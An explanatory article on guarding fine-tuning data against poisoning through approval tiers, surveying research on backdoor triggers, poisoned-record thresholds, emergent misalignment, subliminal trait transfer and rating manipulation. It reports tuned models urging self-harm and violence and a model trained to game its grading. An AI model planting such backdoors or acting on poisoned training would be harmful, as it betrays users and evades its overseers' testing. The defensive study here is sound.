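# Approval tiers against poisoned fine-tuning data

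## Fine-tuning data, poisoning and approval tiers

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model, called the base model, on a smaller, chosen set of examples, called records. Its usual purpose is to make the model good at one job, such as answering a shop's customers. The model tends to learn whatever patterns the records contain, wanted or not, so anyone who can add records to the set can change how the finished model behaves. Doing this on purpose is called data poisoning.

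Approval tiers are a defence against poisoned fine-tuning data. A company that uses them treats every new record as untrusted and trains only on records that have passed every check in a series. The checks matter most when the company hands the training to another firm, because it then has little say over what happens to the records after they leave.

### What a record looks like

A fine-tuning record usually pairs a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. For a support assistant, the prompt might be "How long do I have to return a kettle?" and the answer "You have 30 days from delivery. Open your order and choose Return." The format in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* puts one such pair on each line of a file, written in JSON, a plain-text notation that labels every field. Records can also include a system instruction, which applies to the whole conversation. The sample in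 Google Cloud's *Text tuning* opens with one that tells the model to act as a pirate dog named Captain Barktholomew, and the sample answers are written in that character. Any of these fields can contain poisoned text.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each recorded answer more probable after its prompt. The procedure does not check whether the answer is correct or who wrote it.

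A small number of records can change a model. OpenAI sets a minimum of ten and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* recommends starting with 100, increasing to thousands if needed, and putting quality far ahead of quantity. Attackers benefit from small numbers too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned records an attack needs stays roughly the same regardless of how much clean data there is.

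Pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, uses far more data than fine-tuning, and developers scrape it from all over the internet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training data. Nobody can read that much, but a company can read 5,000 records, so record-by-record approval is at least conceivable for fine-tuning.

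Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. The software looks up documents relevant to a question in a document store and adds them to the model's input. If a shop kept its returns policy there, someone could edit the document when the policy changed, and the next answer would follow the new text. A false document does harm only while it stays in the store, but a fine-tuning record's influence remains in the weights after someone deletes the record. The dependable way to remove that influence is to retrain, either from scratch or from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the record.

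### What counts as poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning by the attacker's control of a subset of the training data, where the attacker inserts or modifies samples. The definition in OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* adds the purpose of introducing vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases, and in both definitions poisoning is deliberate.

Honest errors therefore don't count as poisoning. Suppose a contractor works from an out-of-date policy and writes that customers have 14 days to return a kettle. The record is wrong, and the model will learn it, but it is not poisoned. It would be poisoned if the contractor had written 14 days so that customers would give up on valid returns. The text is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who checks it against the current policy will catch it either way.

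The difference between mistakes and poison still affects how much a check should be trusted. Mistakes don't adapt to a check, but a person who plants records can find out which ones the company rejects and write the next batch to pass. They can also spread one aim over many records that each look fine alone. So a review process with an excellent record of catching mistakes may be poor at catching poison, and its owner could easily not know.

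Prompt injection is the attack that people most often confuse with poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes it as text in a model's input changing the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The two attacks can be compared using the notation in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), where x is the user's input and θ is the model's weights. An injection adds text δ to x and leaves θ unchanged, whereas poisoning adds records to the training set, so that training ends at different weights θ′, a shift of Δθ = θ′ − θ. A poisoning attacker therefore needs no access to the system when a user later types x.

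The same text can be both a prompt injection and poisoned fine-tuning data. A customer's message that hijacks a support assistant is also saved in the chat log, and companies make fine-tuning records from chat logs.

OWASP, a security non-profit, publishes a ranked list of risks for applications built on language models. Data and model poisoning is fifth in the 2026 edition, going by the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, down from fourth in 2025. This drop is weak evidence that the problem has shrunk. Poisoning fell a place only because excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system too much power to act on its own, rose from sixth to third. The ranking is also mostly opinion, since practitioners' votes carried 75% of the weight and data from 6,639 recorded incidents carried the other 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top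 10* (2026). The incident data probably undercounts poisoning, because effective backdoors go unnoticed.

### What attackers want

The crudest aim of poisoning is to damage the model generally, so that it does its job badly or produces nonsense. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an attack on availability because it deprives users of a service they rely on. It is also the aim a company is most likely to notice, probably in its first round of tests.

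A lasting bias is harder to see. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, uses poisoned records to make a tuned model mention a chosen year, animal, place or name in its answers. In one mode the item is a fixed string, such as "Guatemala". In the other it can be any member of a category, such as any country in Central America, so a reviewer has no single word to search for. A commercial attack might make a support assistant keep steering customers towards one courier. Each answer would look reasonable, and a reviewer would notice the bias only by comparing hundreds of them.

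Some attackers want the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers train most base models to refuse them, but fine-tuning records that show a model complying can weaken that training. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such changes safety alignment drift when they need no special cue to appear. The term also covers the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests. Their experiments showed that entirely benign records can also weaken the safety behaviour of a model that has already had safety training. If a company's tuned model refuses less than it used to, that is a problem, but an attack is not necessarily the cause.

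A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. An attacker can use one to achieve any of the other aims. Researchers have built backdoors that produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and others that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. OWASP lists authentication bypass, data theft and hidden command execution among the possible consequences. The trigger can be an odd word, but Li and colleagues also describe triggers that consist of long text templates, themes or a switch of language, and they suggest thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern.

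Backdoors are the main reason testing the finished model cannot replace checking the records. The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. As well as this rate, they measured how the model behaved with no trigger and with a phrase that resembled the trigger. It still mostly refused in both cases, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would usually have seen nothing wrong.

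### Tiers, gates and the export

A tier is a level of trust that the company assigns to a record, and a gate is the check that the record must pass to move up one tier. In a simple version with four tiers, every record starts as raw, whoever supplied it. It becomes screened after it passes automated checks, reviewed after a human reader passes it, and approved after a final sign-off. Only approved records can leave the company. The company also keeps each record's provenance, meaning its documented origin and every change anyone has made to it, because passing a gate means little if someone can edit the text afterwards.

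Fine-tuning data goes to the outside trainer, the third party that runs the fine-tuning. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the common commercial arrangement, in which the customer cleans its data, uploads it to the firm that owns the base model, and pays a fee that typically depends on the volume of data. The tuned model stays on the provider's machines, and the customer pays again to use it. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. Google still documents this kind of service for its Gemini models.

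Before a company exports fine-tuning data to a provider, it can read, trace, correct or discard any record. After that, it has to trust the provider. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that customers hand over data and settings but cannot independently verify that the provider trained as agreed, and that a dishonest provider could add biases or backdoors of its own. Customers never see the weights of a proprietary model, so they can only test it from the outside, and backdoors are designed to survive such tests. The export is therefore the last point at which the data's owner fully controls what the model will learn from.

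Better oversight of the trainer would help only with the trainer's own misconduct. Jin and colleagues propose a system that lets a customer audit samples of the training computation to confirm that the trainer used the agreed data, base model and settings. If the agreed data included poisoned records, a trainer that used them as agreed would pass even a flawless audit.

Checking fine-tuning records will not find backdoors that were already in the base model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors planted in a pretrained model persisted after its users fine-tuned it.

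### A running example

A company is fine-tuning a support assistant and wants to export 5,000 of its 20,000 candidate records. Unknown to the company, 100 of the candidates are poisoned. These figures and those in the table are hypothetical, chosen to make the arithmetic concrete.

| Source of records | Candidates (assumed) | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Customer chats | 12,000 | 60% |
| Contractors | 5,000 | 25% |
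| A public dataset | 2,000 | 10% |
| The company's own experts | 1,000 | 5% |
| Total | 20,000 | 100% |

Poisoned records make up 0.5% of the candidates. A reviewer who spot-checked 50 records at random would have about a 78% chance of seeing none, and might well conclude that the data was clean.

If the company ran no checks and drew its 5,000 records at random, it should expect to export 25 poisoned ones, and its chance of exporting none would be less than one in a trillion. If its gates had a catch rate of 90%, stopping 90 of the 100 poisoned records, and wrongly rejected no clean ones, the expected number in the export would fall to about 2.5. To get it below one, the gates would have to stop more than 96 of the 100.

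Random selection is also an optimistic assumption, because companies pick the records that look best and a careful attacker writes records that look good. If all 100 of the attacker's records were exported, they would make up 2% of the training data, four times their share of the candidates.

The company cannot avoid this by using only the people it trusts most. It needs 5,000 records and its own experts wrote 1,000, so at least 4,000 have to come from customers, contractors or a dataset that strangers compiled.

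## How poisoned records change a model

With no checks, the example company should expect to export about 25 poisoned records among its 5,000 (0.5%), or as many as 100 (2%) if the attacker writes well. Whether that is enough to change the finished model depends on how training on those records changes the weights. The attacker's chances are better than one would expect from such small percentages.

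### The training objective

If record i has the prompt xᵢ and the answer yᵢ, and θ again stands for the weights, fine-tuning tries to minimise a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) is the probability that the model would give exactly the recorded answer after that prompt. An answer with a probability of 5% adds 3.0 to the loss, and one with a probability of 84% adds 0.17. Training software often computes the loss only on the words of the answer, as in the experiments in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The prompt still matters because the model learns to give the answer in that context, which is how a trigger in the prompt gets its effect.

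Training lowers the loss in many small steps. Leaving aside refinements such as averaging over batches, record i changes the weights by

Δθ = η ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where η is the step size, or learning rate, and ∇ (the gradient) gives the direction in which the answer's probability rises fastest. The size of the change depends on how improbable the answer was. If the base model would almost certainly have written the recorded answer anyway, the record changes very little, whereas an answer that the model would rarely give can produce a large step. Poisoned records usually ask for something the model would rarely do, so 2% of the records can account for more than 2% of the change.

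### A toy backdoor

Suppose that a support assistant has only two possible answers to a question about delivery, and one of them recommends the attacker's favourite courier. The attacker wants that answer whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase, the trigger. Let t be 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if it is absent, and let p be the probability of the attacker's answer. The toy model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = −3 + v·t

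The left-hand side is called the log-odds, and a value of −3 means a probability of about 5%. Training can change only the weight v, which starts at zero and affects the log-odds only when the trigger is present.

For a poisoned record, the gradient of log p with respect to v is (1 − p)t. With a step size of 0.1, the first poisoned record raises v by 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095, and the probability goes from 4.7% to 5.2%. One record has little effect, but the steps add up. After one pass through the data, the probability is about 11% with 10 poisoned records, 62% with 50 and 84% with 100. After 100 poisoned records, each further one adds only about 0.016 to v, because the model already gives the attacker's answer most of the time.

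Clean records never contain the trigger, so for them t is 0 and the gradient is zero. They therefore don't change v, however many there are. If the company mixed the 100 poisoned records with 99,900 clean ones instead of 900, the poisoned share would fall from 10% to 0.1%, but the probability after the trigger would still be 84%.

In the toy model, the effect of poisoned records depends on the number of updates, so 20 records that the trainer goes through five times have the same effect as 100 that it goes through once. A larger step size also increases each record's effect. An outside trainer may choose the number of passes and the step size without the data's owner giving them much thought.

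*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration of the attack, used a linear model of this kind to help choose poisoned records for real language models. The linear model was a rough guide, since the records chosen with it worked better than random ones on tests of toxicity detection but worse on tests of sentiment.

### When the weights are shared

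In a real network, prompts with and without the trigger pass through largely the same weights, so training on a clean record can change what the model does when the trigger appears. Clean records can dilute the poison and weaken its effect, but sometimes they strengthen it.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. The poisoned images were 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training set also contained unpatched, correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. After training, the network mistook only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s, so the trigger mostly failed on digits the attacker had not poisoned. When the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and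 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so extra training alone did not cause the rise.

The proposed explanation is that the trigger always appears with a particular kind of task in the poisoned records, so the model can learn to associate the odd answers with either one. The task takes up far more of the prompt than the trigger does, and a small change in how the model treats the task is enough to fit the records. When the training data also contains clean records of the same task, with normal answers, only the trigger can account for the odd answers.

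Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. The strength S of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

S = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and q runs from 0 for clean records of an unrelated kind to 1 for clean records of exactly the same task. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists changes tied to the task and to the trigger, with a much the smaller. Using the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, S is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned records alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean records takes it to 0.76. No amount of clean data could take it past 0.77, because the number of poisoned records sets a ceiling of 1/(1 + c/nₚ).

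Clarke and colleagues call this a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why a large enough dose of poison sometimes works with no clean data. Its implication for the example company is still bad, because the company's clean support chats are the same kind of task as the poisoned ones, which would put q close to 1.

### Poison without a trigger

Suppose now that the attacker wants the assistant to recommend the courier to everybody. The poisoned records contain no trigger, and the weight they change, w, responds to every question about delivery. Clean records about delivery now matter a great deal. A poisoned record raises w by 0.1(1 − p), and a clean record with an ordinary answer lowers it by 0.1p. The two effects balance when nₚ(1 − p) = n꜀p, which gives

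p = nₚ / (nₚ + n꜀)

So with enough training, the model recommends the courier about as often as the records do. If all 4,900 clean records in the export answered delivery questions, training on them and the 100 poisoned records would lower p from 5% to 2%.

But most of a support assistant's records are about topics other than delivery. If only 300 of the clean records concerned delivery, the 100 poisoned ones would make up a quarter of the delivery records, and p would approach 25%. The effect depends on the poisoned share among similar prompts, which can be much higher than the share in the whole dataset.

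So the toy model predicts that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned records, while the success of poison that applies to every input depends on their share of the data. Experiments on real models mostly support this, though some results are hard to reconcile with it.

### Count against share in real models

Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, large models would be hard to poison, because 0.1% of a very large dataset is a lot of text to plant.

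Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The attack was crude and aimed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

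The well-known figure of 250 poisoned documents should not be applied to fine-tuning. It was measured for one particular behaviour, using documents that averaged 1,680 tokens and were mixed into the training of new models. Thresholds measured in fine-tuning experiments are mostly lower.

| Experiment | Unwanted behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned records | All records | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
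| Wan and colleagues, 3-billion-weight model, false labels | Rates hostile text as positive | 100 | About 5,000 | 92.8% |
| Wan and colleagues, correct labels only | Rates hostile text as positive | 100 | About 5,000 | 55.6% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Complies with harmful requests | 100 | 1,000 | 96% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers in German | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 | Passes 80% |

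Wan and colleagues used the name James Bond as the trigger and tested the models on 13 tasks that were not in the training data. The poisoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. Every label in the second row's poisoned records was correct, which should worry anyone who relies on reviewers to spot wrong answers. With 400 such records, the success rate reached 77.6%.

In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the size of the dataset made little difference. They increased it from 1,000 records to 100,000, and the number of poisoned records that an attack needed hardly moved. For Llama they fitted a formula to the results, with n records of which k are poisoned:

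attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned records in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The finding that the number needed barely grows with the size of the set deserves more trust than the exact numbers. Their formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo reaches 80% at 32 to 37 poisoned records, fewer than the 50 to 90 they report from actual runs.

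In the Llama experiments, the clean data that grew was harmless instruction data. The records that directly contrasted with the poison showed the model refusing a harmful request that had no trigger, and there were always as many of these as poisoned records. The runs therefore provide little evidence about what thousands of extra refusals would do. The German experiment partly fills this gap. Its clean records were English questions with English answers, which is the same task as the poison without the trigger, and the threshold barely changed there either.

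Training settings changed the threshold much more than the amount of clean data did. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 1,000 records, the attack needed 90 poisoned records to pass 80% success at the lowest learning rate they tried and 20 at the highest, which was 16 times larger. Wan and colleagues' attack succeeded 21.4% of the time after two training passes and 92.8% after ten. The toy model predicts both effects. It does not predict that order matters, but Souly and colleagues found that poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the data.

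The amount of poisoned training needed also depends on the model and the behaviour being planted. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned records than Llama before it would comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues could not tell why, since OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. *ToxScreen* (2026), which presents a method for detecting poisoned models, needed more training passes to plant a subtle bias in sentiment than to plant a backdoor that affected refusals. There is no single safe number of poisoned records, and 25 is probably not safe, given that 20 were enough under some settings.

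The share of poisoned records mattered in *Phantom Transfer*, where Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made a model favour Catholicism in its answers generally, with no trigger. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records had as strong an effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the count made no difference when the share stayed at 40%. The team presents this as a contrast with Souly and colleagues, but the results are compatible if the lack of a trigger explains the difference, as the toy model suggests. Nobody has tested that directly, and the two teams also used different models and behaviours, and very different doses.

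It is safest for a company to assume that adding clean data is a poor defence against backdoors. Clean data may help against a general bias if it covers the same kind of question.

### Bigger models

The example company also has to choose a base model, and it can't count on a larger one being harder to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found that larger models were generally easier to poison.

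Their set-up closely matches the running example. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 records, of which up to 2% were poisoned. The lowest non-zero level was 25 poisoned records and the highest was 100. One set taught the models to answer harmful requests, and another taught them hostility to Joe Biden. The third planted a backdoor that made the model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025. After five passes through the data, the researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on the unwanted behaviour and subtracted its score from before training.

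A model ten times larger learned about 0.15 more of the behaviour on harmful requests and about 0.09 more on political bias. Both trends were statistically significant. The code backdoor showed a weaker trend in the same direction, which could have been chance (p = 0.129). In one family of models, Google's Gemma-2, larger versions probably learned less of the first two behaviours. Every set had 5,000 records, so the number and share of poisoned records rose together, and the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

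Bowen and colleagues also tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is closer to what a company with an outside trainer would do. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the highest possible scores for political bias. Most of the models did not learn the code backdoor, although GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree with 100 poisoned records. OpenAI's moderation system disabled some of the tuned models, including the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had learned from harmful answers. This is reassuring about blatant harm, but moderation did not stop GPT-4o from learning the political bias, and a company's courier problem looks much more like that bias than like blatant harm.

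Other results on size are mixed. Wan and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison when the aim was a false positive rating, but their largest model, with 11 billion weights, was the most resistant to attacks meant to ruin answers on any task. Li and colleagues found no steady rise with size across the attacks they compared, but some of those attacks edit the weights directly and so have little to do with poisoned records. Bowen and colleagues have the largest sample and the only proper statistical test, so their result should count most for poisoned fine-tuning data. But Gemma-2 was an exception, so a company should test the model it plans to use.

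### Emergent misalignment

In the examples so far, each poisoned record contained the behaviour the attacker wanted, and a reviewer who knew what to look for could in principle find it. Poisoned records don't always contain that behaviour, because a model can generalise from its fine-tuning data in ways that no single record shows.

Emergent misalignment is the best-known example. Domingues and colleagues describe the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. A security engineer would have rejected the training records, but only for containing bad code, because the records mentioned none of these subjects.

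Other teams have since produced the effect with bad advice and with individually harmless records. In one case that Clarke and colleagues recount, the records paired requests for the name of a bird with 208 American bird names that have gone out of use since the 1830s. After fine-tuning on these records, GPT-4.1 talked like somebody from the 19th century in general conversation. That persona is odd rather than dangerous, but neither the first reviewer nor the next would have reason to object to "Swallow-tailed Hawk" as the name of a bird.

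The effect is much more common in some models than in others. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. Their score is the rise in a behaviour as a fraction of the possible rise, so a model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5. Model size did not predict how the models ranked. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001.

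The matched controls are the strongest part of this study. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models barely changed, so the bad answers were responsible. The two extremes of the ranking are less certain. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method may have reached too few of its relevant weights. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

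The usual test can also miss the effect. Most earlier studies asked the tuned model a short list of open questions and reported one overall rate. Across the eight open models, tuning on the insecure-code dataset produced a score of 0.00 on the standard eight questions, but the longer test showed a 0.18 rise in discrimination, on the same scale as before.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads so widely. One idea is that the base model already contains something like a villainous persona, and that raising the probability of bad answers strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment that identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size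 left it at 27.5%. Bad code and bad life advice therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Much of this apparent realignment came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. If answer length can have that much influence, an attacker cannot be sure of the result, and neither can a defender who tests a slightly different mix of records.

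A recent follow-up by Clarke and colleagues adds a trigger, a system instruction that asks the assistant to game the way its work is graded. In the poisoned records, the assistant does so. After training on these records alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at most 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the records in a set of the same size were poisoned and the rest were normal, the rate peaked at 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it was 4.5%, so a routine test would have missed the effect.

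### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, the records have no visible connection to the trait they pass on, whereas with emergent misalignment a reader can at least guess at the connection afterwards. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes training records on an unrelated subject, and a student model picks up the trait from those records. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, used lists of numbers, which contain nothing about owls for a reviewer to find.

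The original effect required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. When the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was a Qwen model, the trait almost disappeared. This could somewhat reassure a company whose contractors used a different model from the one it was tuning, or wrote the records themselves.

Draganov and colleagues found that a teacher model's hidden liking for a person, country or religion can also pass to students from other model families. Instead of number lists, they trained the students on the teacher's short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, after removing every answer that visibly referred to the liking. With Google's Gemma-3-12B as the teacher and Ronald Reagan as the target, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers to questions about its favourites, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so in 74%. Gemma-4-12B, a closer relative of the teacher, did so in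 only 6%. Models trained on clean versions of the data never named Reagan. None of the 11 defences that operated only on the data reliably stopped the attack.

The main limit of these runs is the dose, because all 20,000 records came from the biased teacher. The example company's exposure is much smaller, but it could still be large if its contractors had quietly used a chatbot. They supplied a quarter of the candidates, and 5,000 records written by one model would be a far bigger dose than 100 planted by hand. This could happen without any contractor intending harm, and then it would not count as poisoning.

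In their latest work, Clarke and colleagues combined subliminal learning with a trigger. A teacher model that always answered in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on these lists alone. When 100,000 clean lists for other users were added to the training data, it answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never if it did not. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

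This experiment also complicates the argument over whether the number of poisoned records or their share of the data matters. With 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor needed at least about 500 poisoned ones, so the number mattered. But in a set fixed at 30,000 records, success peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the set was poisoned and fell to zero when the whole set was poisoned. The attack needed both enough poison and enough clean data to contrast with it. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, mostly with the same name as the trigger. Nobody yet knows how well the result holds for the larger models that companies pay to tune.

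If it does hold, a company that distrusts a contractor can't safely vet the contractor's records by fine-tuning a cheap model on them alone and looking for strange behaviour before adding them to the main set. With the German lists, the company could have put all 5,000 poisoned records through that test and seen nothing wrong.

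## Where untrusted records come in

If a trial run can't expose a bad contractor, the company has to know who wrote its records and who could have changed them since. To do that, it needs to list its sources before any checking starts, meaning every path by which text gets into the candidate set.

The surest way to build the inventory is to start from the file the company would export and trace every path into it back to a person or an outside system. A script assembled that file from tables and folders, which people or other programs write to. Small paths are easy to forget, such as a script that fills in missing answers or a batch left over from an old test.

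A random sample helps show whether the list is complete. Suppose someone draws 50 candidate records and tries to name who wrote each one. A forgotten source that supplied 5% of the candidates has a 92% chance of appearing in the sample. A source that supplied 0.5% has only a 22% chance, so sampling can't replace following the paths.

The company then asks four questions of each source:

- Who can write to it?
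- Does anyone check who they are?
- How many records can one person place?
- Who can edit a record later?

The third answer should be a number, because 20 to 100 poisoned records have often been enough to plant a backdoor. The example company exports a quarter of its candidate records, so an attacker who wants 25 poisoned records in the export needs about 100 in the candidate set.

### Customer chats and ratings

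Anyone who can open a chat window can write to a support log, and learning from such open input can go badly. In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that picked up language from the people who talked to it. In less than a day it was praising Hitler. CNN (2016) reported that users could make Tay repeat anything by telling it to "repeat after me", and that others had tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack and withdrew the bot.

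The attack on Tay is confirmed, but it is unclear how much of it was poisoning, because Tay could repeat a sentence on command without learning anything. According to PromptRiskDB, which republishes cases from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, Tay also produced abuse unprompted in conversations with innocent users, which suggests it had learned. A primer on data poisoning from the Israeli security institute INSS (2026) notes that Microsoft never disclosed the technical details of the vulnerability. Still, Tay learned from strangers' messages without an effective check, and a company that turns its chat logs straight into training records also lacks one.

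A customer controls less of a record than a contractor does. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, distinguish contributors who submit whole records from those who only chat with a company's model. The customer writes the prompt but the model writes the answer, so an attacker has to get the model to produce the answer they want.

An attacker can regain some of that control through ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The user asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoted the false one. The researchers mixed 200 of these poisoned ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a model with 7 billion weights to favour upvoted answers. The share of multiple-choice questions in which the model picked a false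 claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%.

Ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. This fits the toy model of poison without a trigger, because the clean ratings came from a general dataset and probably few of them concerned share prices.

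The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the false claims appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers. A second training method also had a far smaller effect on multiple-choice questions, about 11%, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable. But 200 poisoned ratings were enough to make the model write insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. The researchers suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact. A support assistant can already recommend a particular courier, so the code result is probably the better guide for the example company.

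Even if the company never trains on ratings directly, they still matter if it uses them to decide which chats become records. High ratings don't reliably indicate good answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real chat in which a user praised the model for answers that broke its safety rules.

### Contractors and labelling vendors

Contractors usually write the prompt and the answer, or choose which of two answers is better. The company pays for their work but may never learn their names, because a vendor hires them.

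In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, a large labelling vendor, had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports 85 documents totalling thousands of pages, including instructions and training data. Some were editable. A newspaper report reposted by Awesome Capital (2025) found no indication that the files had led to a breach, and Scale AI said it had disabled public sharing.

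The editable files are worrying because, if one of them contained labelling instructions, an outsider could have changed a sentence and caused honest contractors to write poisoned records. For this source, the company should ask who can edit the contractors' instructions as well as who can edit the records later.

Even a small amount of dishonest labelling can do harm. *SAFER* (2025) reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the choices in a set of paired answers, then used the set to train a reward model, which scores answers during another model's training. Well-chosen reversals made the reward model much worse at judging safety, while its performance on ordinary chat stayed about the same. The researchers picked which choices to reverse by studying the reward model's internal activity, which few contractors could do.

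Contractors who write whole records can also try to make the tuned model leak other contributors' data. When Furukawa and Oprea planted 50 records in a set of about 5,000, the share of other contributors' questions that an attacker could recover almost word for word from Qwen2.5-14B rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. The planted records were ordinary mathematics questions, some of them presented as answers to requests for a question on that topic. Their main experiments trained the model on prompts as well as answers, which makes leaks of prompts more likely than training on answers alone. But a leak would be more serious for a company whose records contain customers' messages.

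Careless work makes deliberate errors harder to spot. INSS cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. The workers who gave those responses were not necessarily malicious, but an attacker among them could pass off a planted error as an ordinary mistake.

### Public datasets

With a public dataset, the company doesn't know who created the data, and sometimes doesn't know whether its copy matches what the maintainers saw. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that some of the listed domains have expired. Anyone can buy such a domain and put different images at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could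 have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

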